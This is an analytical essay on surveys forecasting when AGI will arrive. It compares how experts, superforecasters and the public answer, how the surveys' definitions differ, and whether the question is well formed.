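# Forecasting the Date of AGI: How Experts and Laypeople Answer, and Whether the Question Is Well Formed

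## What does a question about the date of AGI ask?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities roughly as broad and as good as a human's. The field has no agreed definition, but people have been asking for more than fifty years when AGI will arrive. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists on how long it would take to get "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 50 of the 123 people who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports both polls and a larger one that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016, and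 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts monthly since June 2025.

The people who run these polls essentially ask by what year there is a 50% chance that machines will surpass human intelligence. Most of the terms in that question need to be defined before anyone can answer it, and different pollsters have defined them differently.

### Four wordings

Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because they thought existing terms would tie their questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. They also thought that talk of "human-level" intelligence provoked resistance. So they coined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) and defined it by the work a machine can do. AI Impacts kept the name in 2016 but changed the definition, partly out of concern that people had taken the old one to describe a fairly low level of performance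 (*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). It also asked some respondents about the *full automation of labour*, which covers occupations, whereas its version of HLMI covers tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues used both definitions again in the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

The fourth wording is from a question about AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), answered in April and May 2026. The institute published it in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

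| Term and survey | What machines must be able to do | Cost | Laboratory or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012–13 | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | No condition | Must exist |
| HLMI, AI Impacts since 2016 | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Below human workers | "feasibility, not adoption" |
| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts since 2016 | For every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" | Below human workers | "feasibility, not adoption" |
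| AGI, LEAP 2026 | "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", by the standard of 2025, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks | At most five times equivalent human labour | Commercially available |

Both AI Impacts definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The HLMI wording has varied somewhat since 2016. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the same wording for researchers who had taken part before and a different wording for a new sample.

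A footnote in the LEAP post gives a second definition of the event, as the first year in which a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition is stricter in comparing the system with the top human instead of someone at the 90th percentile, but looser in requiring "the vast majority" of tasks instead of 90% of the tasks in every occupation, and it has no cost limit. The post presents both as the definition, and a reader cannot tell from the post which one the panelists had in mind.

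### Filling in the blanks

The definitions differ on whether a single machine must do all the work. Müller and Bostrom define HLMI as "one" that can carry out most professions, which suggests a single versatile system. The AI Impacts wording uses the plural "machines", so ten thousand specialised devices, each better than people at one job, would seem to qualify. LEAP defines AGI as a single commercial system. The difference matters to anyone who cares about generality, since a large enough collection of narrow machines could do all the work in an economy without any of them being general.

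The wordings differ just as much in which human they compare the machine with. One expert whom Müller and Bostrom approached replied that they could not say what a "typical human" is, though they eventually agreed to answer. AI Impacts refers to "human workers" without specifying how good they are. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) chooses a well-educated adult and proposes giving the machine the same batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. A system that beats the typical accountant may lose to the best one, so the same machine can pass one standard and fail another. LEAP fixes the standard at 2025 performance, but under the other wordings it rises if human workers improve, for instance by using AI tools themselves.

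Questions about the date of AGI differ in which tasks a machine must be able to do. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have explained "most human professions". It could mean most entries on a list of professions, or the professions that most working people are in. A machine that could drive, sell, clean and do office work might cover much of the workforce but very few of the professions on the list. "Every task" is much stricter, because a machine that could do everything except rewire an old house would not meet it. LEAP excludes physical work, so its question doesn't require the rewiring.

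The surveys treat cost differently, which is easy to overlook. A system that did everything a good lawyer does at three times the lawyer's price would meet LEAP's cost condition but fail the AI Impacts one. Price would not matter under the 2012–13 wording.

The date also depends on whether the question is about a machine in a laboratory or a machine in use. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages: a system first has a capability, people build it into their products and work, and society measurably changes. These stages can be far apart in time. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, though software spreads faster. The researchers point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who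 expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Even specialists can get this distinction wrong. The RAND report, which language models largely drafted and researchers then checked, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although survey respondents were told to think about feasibility. In one passage it also attributes the "typical human" wording to the 2023 survey, which had dropped it. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their own respondents also took full automation to require deployment.

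The last blank is the "50% chance", which expresses a person's confidence, since the coming century can't be repeated to measure a frequency. A forecaster's *median date* is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median date is 2045 may think 2030 and 2090 are both quite possible. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a war that halts research would not count against anyone's forecast.

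Groups also have median dates, which researchers calculate in different ways. In the 2012–13 survey, the median is the middle answer, with half of the respondents' 50% years falling before 2040 and half after. The mean of the same answers is later, 2081, because the menu ran to the year 5000 while no answer could be earlier than the present. For both figures, Müller and Bostrom excluded the seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% mark. Grace and colleagues instead fit a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and take the year in which the average passes 50%. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

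LEAP's date of 2050 is different because it assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. Before giving a year, the panelists gave the probability that this assumption is true, and the median expert said 80%. A person who answered 80% and 2050 would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, so their unconditional 50% date would be later.

The LEAP question also comes with *resolution criteria*, the written rule for judging whether a forecast was right. A definition alone doesn't specify who will judge or what test they will use. Under LEAP's rule, the panelists vote, and the event occurs when more than half of them agree that AGI exists. Strictly speaking, the panelists were predicting their colleagues' opinions. A panelist who expects those colleagues to be slow to agree should therefore name a later year than the one in which they believe AGI will arrive.

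### Four ways to have no usable answer

People who call the AGI question unanswerable may have any of four complaints in mind, and each has a different remedy.

The mildest problem a question can have is that nobody knows the answer yet. A sack of rice holds a definite number of grains, even if nobody has counted them. If the date of AGI is like that, the question is well formed, and forecasters need more evidence or simply have to wait.

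A term may also have several meanings. "Which is the largest city in the world?" has one answer by area and another by population, and the population figure depends on whether you include the suburbs. Once you say which you mean, the question has a clear answer. Sarma and colleagues think much of the disagreement over AGI is of this kind. They call AGI a family of related concepts and list eight definitions. Some concern performance at work, and others concern automating AI research or changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

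Vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary, is harder to get rid of. People agree on what "dark" means, and that noon is light and midnight is dark, but even a perfect record of the light level at every minute in between would not show the minute it got dark. A town that needs to switch on its street lamps can pick a level and call everything below it dark, but it has then chosen the boundary rather than discovered it. Phrases like "most professions" and "the vast majority of tasks" also lack a sharp boundary.

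Finally, a question may assume something false. "In what year did Lisbon host the Olympic Games?" has no correct answer, because Lisbon never has, and replying "I don't know" would wrongly suggest that it has. Something a question takes for granted is called a *presupposition*. The AGI question presupposes that machines will surpass humans at some point, and the "never" box and LEAP's preliminary question about 2100 are there to allow for the possibility that they won't. It also presupposes that machines have not surpassed humans already. And it seems to presuppose that one thing can have more intelligence than another. Müller and Bostrom wrote that it is unclear whether intelligence can be compared as "more" or "less" along a single dimension. Their definition by professions avoided this problem, since one can ask whether a machine does a job as well as a person without ranking the two minds.

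### Who is answering

"Expert" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Müller and Bostrom's experts were people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Only 29 of the 170 replies came from the most cited group. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises this, and adds that people who work on general intelligence were the most eager to reply and might be expected to favour early dates.

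AI Impacts uses a clearer test, counting as an expert anyone who has recently published at a leading machine-learning venue. Its weakness is that many of these people don't reply to the surveys, and some researchers no longer publish. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors the team approached for the 2016 survey responded. The latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a response rate of 10%. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they did. Grace and colleagues also caution that people who know AI research are not necessarily good at forecasting.

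*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of experts than the AI Impacts sample. Its 339 panelists include highly cited computer scientists, technical staff at AI companies, policy specialists and economists. An economist would not have qualified for the AI Impacts sample.

A *superforecaster* is someone with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of those in LEAP scored in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site. The questions were mainly geopolitical, so a superforecaster may know no more about AI than a layperson. *Laypeople*, whom LEAP calls the general public, are everyone else.

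There are two disputes about this question. The first is whether experts and laypeople treat it differently, with laypeople naming a year and experts first asking what it means. Surveys are poorly suited to settling this, because everyone who answers must give a year and people who object to the question can decline to respond. The second dispute is whether the question is *well formed*, meaning that its terms are clear enough and its assumptions true enough for some answer to be correct. This had become a practical matter by the autumn of 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted that the company's new model Astra might open the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. LEAP's experts had given 2050 a few months earlier. Different definitions must explain part of that gap, but they do not obviously explain all of it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii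 avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small poll of 103 AI researchers by the trade site Cybernews, in which everyone had the same definition of AGI, a system at least as good as a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Their answers still differed, with about 22% saying that AGI already exists and 52% saying that reaching it will take a fundamental breakthrough.

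## What dates do laypeople give, and how do they compare with experts' dates?

For several years, the best-known survey finding was that laypeople and experts give the same dates for AGI, but that finding came from a mistake. Later surveys have mostly found a gap between the two groups, though which group gives earlier dates varies. These surveys provide little information about people who decline to answer them.

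### A finding that rested on the wrong column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 published statements about the future of AI, the earliest from 1950. Ninety-five gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when the author gave a range. He and Sotala then compared 62 predictions they judged to be by experts with 33 they judged to be by journalists, writers and amateurs. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the others. The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from non-expert ones. They suspected that both groups were guessing in much the same way.

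In 2016 Katja Grace pointed out on the AI Impacts blog that the published spreadsheet doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. It has eight columns for how each predictor arrived at a date, such as a causal model or a philosophical argument, and one of them is "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions have a mark and 33 do not, the same numbers Armstrong and Sotala had given for experts and non-experts. Someone had apparently misread the column as recording whether the predictor was an expert. Sotala thought this must be what had happened, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

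"Expert authority" seems to cover both experts who gave their intuition without further reasons and laypeople who relied on an expert's opinion. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computer speeds would have counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appear in both groups, so the comparison was partly between people and themselves. These repeats make up only a little over 10% of the data. Grace thought the column tracked expertise to some degree, but not well enough to support a conclusion about experts.

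The correction removed the evidence that experts and laypeople agree, but it did not show that they disagree. Grace did not have time to sort the predictors again, but Armstrong supplied a new count that divided them into four groups. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. Half of the predictions in the "everyone else" group put AI more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of those by AGI researchers. The "everyone else" group is the closest the database has to laypeople, and its members expected AI later than the specialists did. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and people whose predictions are published are not representative of the public.

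The predicted dates also remain clustered. When the two original groups are combined, 34 of the 95 predictions are for 16 to 25 years ahead, and that count doesn't depend on who made them. Sarma and colleagues still cited the pattern in April 2026, but warned that the dataset is limited.

Another weakness of published predictions is that they come from people who wanted to make them. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on Sotala's behalf, Stuart Armstrong compared the database with Donald Michie's poll of computer scientists in the early 1970s. None of Michie's respondents expected adult-level AI within five years. One said ten years, 16 said twenty, 20 said fifty and 26 said more than fifty. The median answer was therefore fifty years, or about 2023, much later than most of the published forecasts. (These figures are head counts, since as percentages they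 would leave out more than a third of the sample. They add up to 63, so perhaps four of the 67 people polled gave no answer.) Armstrong took this as some evidence that most experts are more pessimistic than the ones the public hears from, but noted that it was a single data point.

### Surveys in which the public expected it sooner

A fair comparison puts the same question to both groups at about the same time. Toby Walsh did this in January and February 2017 for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. He surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists, and 548 readers of an article on The Conversation, a website on which academics write for the public. All 849 saw Müller and Bostrom's wording of HLMI, which is about most human professions. Their median answers were:

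| Chance that HLMI exists | Article readers | AI experts | Robotics experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2026 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 50% | 2039 | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% | 2060 | 2109 | 2118 |

The readers' 50% date is 22 years earlier than the AI experts'. These dates are approximate, because respondents chose from a menu of 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the options. The experts' 90% dates are especially uncertain because the menu had no specific years after 2100. The gap at 50% is too wide for this imprecision to matter much.

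Of the readers, 85% had a degree, so they were not typical laypeople. They had also just read an article about a computer program that beat some of the world's best poker players and about how many tasks machines could take over. That could have led them to give earlier dates. The questionnaire is a less likely cause. Readers judged whether automation threatened each of 70 occupations before they answered the questions about HLMI, but the experts judged the same 70.

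Who counts as an expert can matter as much as the difference between experts and laypeople. Walsh's readers gave almost the same 50% date as Müller and Bostrom's experts, whose median was 2040. Walsh attributed this to the many AGI researchers in the earlier sample, but that is only a partial explanation. The AGI researchers did give the earliest date in that survey, 2040, but participants from the conference on the philosophy of AI gave 2048 and members of the Greek AI association gave 2050, which are still more than a decade earlier than the dates Walsh's experts gave.

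In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for *High-level machine intelligence*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than today's median human does each one. Respondents' median probabilities that such machines would exist were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe then combined the answers with the curve-averaging method that AI Impacts had used for its 2016 survey of experts. The public's average curve passed 50% in 2026, while the experts' passed it in 2061.

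It is now 2026, and people disagree about whether any existing system meets a definition like this one. Even if none does, the forecast has not failed, because it gave only even odds.

The two groups answered different questions, because the experts' definition required machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap. They thought the gap was too large, and they said that a 2017 pilot study had used the experts' definition and produced similar answers, with a median probability of 44% by 2027. The pilot is weak evidence, because it actually asked about computer systems that "operate with the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much easier standard than the experts' definition. The size of the gap doesn't settle the matter either, because experts' own dates have since differed by nearly seventy years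 depending on the definition used.

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* is a better comparison. Machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". That wording is close to what Zhang and Dafoe had asked the public about, so the definition is unlikely to account for most of the 34-year difference between the two groups' dates.

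In the GovAI sample, the 195 people with a degree in computer science or engineering gave short-term forecasts much closer to the general public's than to AI researchers'. Their median probability was 50% by 2028, only slightly below everyone else's. They differed more about the distant future, giving 73% by 2068, compared with 88% for the others.

Five years later Americans gave even earlier dates. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS). Between May and July 2023, the institute asked a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults how many years it would be until the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. Excluding people who answered "never", the median was two years for AGI, or mid-2025, and five years for each of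 the others.

This result is hard to interpret. According to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, respondents saw no definitions of the three terms. Specialists often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for roughly the same thing, yet the public expected AGI three years before human-level AI. Some people may have taken "general" to mean useful for many purposes, which arguably described ChatGPT, then about six months old. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public site whose questions come with definitions, also gave dates in a strange order. In December 2023, their dates implied that superintelligence would arrive four years before AGI.

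### Surveys in which the public expects it later, or never

A year after AIMS, a survey in Sweden got very different results. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that 1,026 of the 4,046 randomly sampled adults invited took part between June and October 2024. Participants were first asked whether they thought AI would bring machines that match humans at every type of job, and 71.6% of those who gave a usable answer said it would never happen. Only those who said yes were asked when.

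So many people said "never" that the sample as a whole has no median date. Among the 28% who expected AGI, the median answer was 11 to 15 years away, or roughly 2035 to 2039, which is about what Walsh's readers had said. According to the Swedish paper's abstract, respondents placed AGI more than 20 years away, but the paper's table shows that only 5.4% of the sample, about a fifth of those who gave a date, chose that option.

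Experts choose "never" less often than laypeople. Walsh reports that in 2016 Oren Etzioni asked 80 fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive, and 25% said never. In Sweden 66% of laypeople said that AI would never lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, though that question added loss of control to superintelligence. The wording about jobs may also have encouraged scepticism. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that it resembles full automation of labour, which even AI researchers in 2023 gave only a 50% chance of happening by 2116.

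In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions, which allows a closer comparison. The public members are mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. In April and May 2026, it asked all three groups when an AI system would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The question uses the *time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR of the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The median date was 2037 for the public, 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters, so here the public expected slower progress than the other two groups.

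The groups differed much less about the near future. The public predicted an 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The public's two answers are consistent only if progress slows sharply, because going from 3 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2037 means doubling about once every seven years. While the survey was still open, METR added a single new model to its chart, and the record rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours and 6 minutes. Some members of the public may have expected a slowdown, while others may have answered each question without thinking about the other.

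The public also expects AI to matter less. LEAP uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver on which Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The same people gave ratings for 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. In the next wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%.

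None of these answers is a date for AGI. The institute's post on the spring wave gives AGI years for experts and superforecasters but not for the public, so it doesn't show that laypeople now expect AGI later than experts do. Someone could expect slow progress at programming and still think AGI is close, as they understand the term.

It is also unclear how much public opinion has changed. Between 2018 and 2026 the experts' dates moved earlier, the surveys drew on different kinds of people, and the questions went from broad definitions to a specific test. None of these surveys asked the public the same question at both ends of the period. A change in opinion is an especially poor explanation for the difference between AIMS and the Swedish survey, which took place only about a year apart. The two surveys differed in country, question wording and question format, any of which could have had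 a large effect.

### What a layperson's date measures

People who give a date on a questionnaire may have already believed it, recently picked it up from the news, or come up with it because they were asked for one.

The best evidence that people produce dates on request is in AIMS. Its main wave in 2023 asked 1,169 Americans whether AI could ever be sentient, meaning capable of positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. Some 38.2% said yes, 23.8% said never and 38.0% were not sure. The survey also asked the same people how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, but without a "not sure" option. To that question, 10% said never, 20% said AI was already sentient and 70% entered a number. So at least half of the sample gave a date or said "already" for something they had not said was possible. Anthis and colleagues caution that the two questions are not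 directly comparable, partly because of the missing option. Sentience is also not the same as general intelligence, though there is no obvious reason why people would be surer about AGI.

Other surveys gave people just as little opportunity to say they didn't know. Walsh's menu of answers didn't include "I don't know." Zhang and Dafoe's table of dates includes all 2,000 respondents, but on other questions about HLMI that offered this option, about 18% chose it when asked whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, and 12% when asked whether they supported developing it.

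Uncertain respondents may have helped to produce the date of 2026. Zhang and Dafoe asked first for the probability by 2028, and a person with no idea may well write down something near 50%. If enough people do this, the average curve will pass 50% close to whichever year comes first on the form. The middle half of the answers for 2028 ran from 30% to 70%, which is consistent with this explanation but also with people having thought about the question and being undecided. A simple test would be to ask a similar group about 2038 first.

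One commenter on *Quick polls on AI timelines*, an online poll, drew a random number between 1 and 275, the range of years on offer, and got 133, which gave a date of 2158. The commenter wondered whether they could come up with a median year more likely to be accurate than that.

There is less evidence that laypeople's dates follow the news. Americans gave earlier dates for sentient AI in the spring 2023 AIMS wave than in the late 2021 wave. Between the two waves, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the wording of the question also changed, and Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the result. LEAP's results suggest the opposite, because the public hardly changed its ratings of AI's impact over the nine months in which experts and superforecasters raised theirs.

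Many lay dates seem to reflect some opinion about AI. In Walsh's survey, people who gave later dates for HLMI also thought that automation threatened fewer occupations. The article readers, whose dates were the earliest, put an average of 36.5 of the 70 occupations at risk within two decades, against 31.1 for AI experts and 29.0 for robotics experts. Among the Swedes who gave dates, those who expected machines to do every job soon also tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence soon, with a correlation of 0.70, though part of that may come from a habit of ticking early boxes. Self-rated knowledge of AI seems to matter little, since its correlation with the date for machines doing every job was 0.02. Fors Connolly and colleagues say it is unclear how informed the public's guesses are. Most plausibly, a lay date expresses a general sense of how fast AI is moving, which people turn into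 a year when surveyed.

If so, these surveys are weak evidence that laypeople simply name a year while experts challenge the question itself. Nearly four in ten Americans chose "not sure" about sentient AI when that option was offered, and the experts who filled in Walsh's questionnaire had to choose from the same options as everyone else. None of these studies reports what laypeople would say if they were first asked what "AGI" means.

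## What do experts do with the question before they answer it?

When experts have had a chance to comment on the question, many have criticised or changed it, but most of them have also given a number. The form Müller and Bostrom sent out in 2012 and 2013 ended with a space for comments. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page on the website of a conference series on the philosophy of AI, reproduces 70 of them. The blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed AI researchers in writing from 2011 to 2013, and the author Martin Ford interviewed others for a 2018 book. Both asked for dates.

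### The comments on the 2012–13 survey

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and received 170 replies. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 49% among those from the conference on the philosophy of AI, 29% among the most cited authors and 10% among members of the Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely or the idea confused would ignore the invitation, so they asked the most cited authors to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

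Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year. Two people (1.2%) ticked it for a 10% chance of HLMI, seven (4.1%) for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. Someone who ticked it only for the 90% chance may still have thought HLMI more likely than not, so very few respondents ruled it out.

Another answer on the same form is hard to reconcile with this. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom gave people a list of research approaches and asked which might contribute most to HLMI. About 30 people (17.8% of respondents) ticked the last option, "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that literally should have ticked "never" for all three dates. But only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% mark, so more than 20 of the 30 either gave a year or left the answer blank. Some of them may have taken the option to mean that no single method would be enough.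 Any who meant it literally but still gave a year did much the same as the Americans who gave a date for sentient AI without having said that it was possible.

Fourteen of the 70 comments find fault with the main questions. Seven object to the terms, three object to the questions' assumptions, three say a different question would be better, and one calls the questions "kind of meaningless" because progress is non-linear. Five more comments criticize the answer options or the questionnaire as a whole. Other readers might sort a few of these differently, but objectors would still be a minority of commenters. The 14 are about 8% of everyone who replied, although the 100 people with no published comment may have had objections they didn't write down.

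Müller and Bostrom said that a number of comments concerned the difficulty of formulating good questions, and "much fewer" the difficulty of predicting. The comments are more evenly balanced than that. About eleven mention how hard or uncertain prediction is, and some of these also complain about the questions. Robert Wenzel, who had been attending AI conferences since the 1990s, thought it nearly impossible to say when AGI would arrive, but did not complain about what the word meant.

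### Making the question answerable

The most common response was to ask for a better definition. One anonymous respondent in the PT-AI comments asked whether a system programmed for one profession would count as HLMI, or whether it had to learn professions as people do. More than a decade before people in the industry began to suggest that AGI had arrived, the respondent wrote that the target may already have been reached if purpose-built systems count. Whether it has been reached depends on what "most" means and on how you divide up human work. "Scientist" can be one profession or hundreds, such as "nuclear fission researcher", and the finer the division, the harder it is for machines to cover most of the list.

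A second anonymous respondent made the related point that a machine combining several narrow programs, such as one for medical diagnosis and another for legal work, might satisfy the definition without being generally intelligent. Caspar Bowden asked whether HLMI would need a robot body, since a program could be an accountant but not a tennis player. Argyris Dentsoras, who works on engineering design, assumed that physical work was included. Two people who agreed about the likely pace of research could give very different dates if only one of them included physical work.

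J. Mark Bishop made the most detailed objection. He called the date question "ill-formed" because it doesn't specify what a profession is. He also pointed out that someone might expect machines to match people in several tightly specified professions by a certain year without expecting any one machine to do most professions. In his view, combining small, separate systems would not produce generality, which would require a further level of "holistic" understanding. He could not seriously imagine a machine achieving that understanding by following an algorithm.

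Bishop's first two points are about the wording, and a pollster could resolve them by listing the professions and saying whether one system must do them all. His last point is a claim about what machines can do, and it led him to answer "never" to the date question. But if the question were too ill-formed to have a correct answer, "never" would not be correct either. Bishop seems to have understood one reading of the question well enough to conclude that HLMI in that sense will never exist.

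Other experts split the question up. One anonymous respondent wanted to place the major breakthroughs on a timeline and estimate the probability of each disruptive event separately, which is close to the formal decomposition some forecasters use. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu used a similar approach to reach a date. He divided the brain into regions and wrote that researchers already knew the basic algorithms for more than half of those involved in high-level thought and control. He guessed that they would find the principles behind the rest between 2015 and 2019, and concluded that HLMI would arrive between 2017 and 2025. Breaking the problem down did not make him cautious, because the date still depended on a guess about the regions nobody understood.

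A third approach was to give dates that hold only under certain assumptions. Kruel asked researchers to assume beneficial political and economic development and no global catastrophe, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Kevin Korb, who works on machine learning, answered 2050, 2200 and 2500, but said that the assumptions were unrealistic because there would be disruptions, so his dates depend on conditions he didn't expect to hold.

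Korb added another condition when Kruel asked how hard it would be to get from human-level AI to something substantially better. He expected machines to go far beyond human level if researchers reached it through breakthroughs in AI design, but thought this might never happen if they got there by copying detailed recordings of a brain. A forecaster who thinks both routes are possible has to weigh them before giving a date for machines that surpass humans, and that date could be much later than the date for machines that match humans.

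### Answering a different question

Some experts replaced the question with one they preferred, as Alan Turing did in 1950 when he replaced "Can machines think?" with a conversation game. Tijn van der Zant, a roboticist who expected HLMI this century, wrote in the PT-AI comments that asking whether and when it will arrive was the wrong approach. He wanted to know what research would make the technology more likely to help people than to wipe them out. Roman Yampolskiy called the date "completely irrelevant" because what matters is HLMI's impact, whether it takes 20 years or 500. That is a reasonable view of priorities, but it doesn't show that the question about dates is flawed, since someone deciding which safety research to fund first would also want to know how long they had.

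Monica Anderson, the founder of a small AI company, gave Kruel dates for his question (2020, 2026 and 2034) and then proposed an easier one. She asked when a program would truly understand a human language as well as a 14-year-old does, and gave a 10% chance by 2014, 50% by 2018 and 90% by 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and people still disagree about whether such programs understand anything. Her question is about a much narrower ability than general intelligence, but it has the same problem, because she didn't say how to tell true understanding from a good imitation.

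Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also accepted that it makes sense to ask when AI will surpass humans, but he declined to give a date and discussed whether it can and by how much. In *Superintelligence*, a blog post about a January 2022 newspaper article, he wrote that there is no scientific basis for headlines such as "Artificial intelligence could surpass the human brain by 2029". Research can stall for a long time or speed up after a breakthrough, and he thought that the more precise a prediction seemed, the warier readers should be. But he was confident that people will be able to build AI smarter than themselves. He argued that brains are complex machines, so some level of intelligence is clearly possible, and that engineers could leave out some human biases and add more memory and data. He thought it far from certain that anyone could build AI *wildly* more intelligent than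 people.

In his later *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio proposes that people consider a sequence of better-defined events that could lead to catastrophe, rather than try to predict catastrophe directly. He includes a reader poll about these events. IBTimes UK's *AI Creator Outlines Why Jobs Survive For Now* quotes him saying in a December 2025 interview that it was "a matter of time" before AI could do most human cognitive jobs. That remark describes a fairly specific event but gives no year, much like his position in the earlier post.

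### Rejecting an assumption, or declining

Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, wrote in the PT-AI comments that most of the questionnaire made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible. He wanted an option for those who doubted that anyone would ever achieve it. He also objected to two later questions, in which respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist and then say how soon superintelligence would follow and whether the results would be good. His complaint is stronger against these two than against the question about dates, which had a "never" box. Doubters who answered the later two had to describe a future they didn't expect, and Müller and Bostrom averaged their answers with everyone else's.

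The share of experts who reject the assumption that machines will match humans seems to depend a good deal on what the machines must do. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of respondents to a 2006 Dartmouth poll said machines would never simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Fewer said "never" to two narrower questions: 21% thought people would never understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate human thought, and 14% said the same of the brain's architecture. Müller and Bostrom's own survey asked only about machines that could do most human jobs, and 4% said "never" when asked for the year by which such machines would be 50% likely to exist. Different people answered the two surveys, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But "every other aspect" is very demanding, and someone could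 consistently say "never" to the Dartmouth question and still expect machines to do most human jobs.

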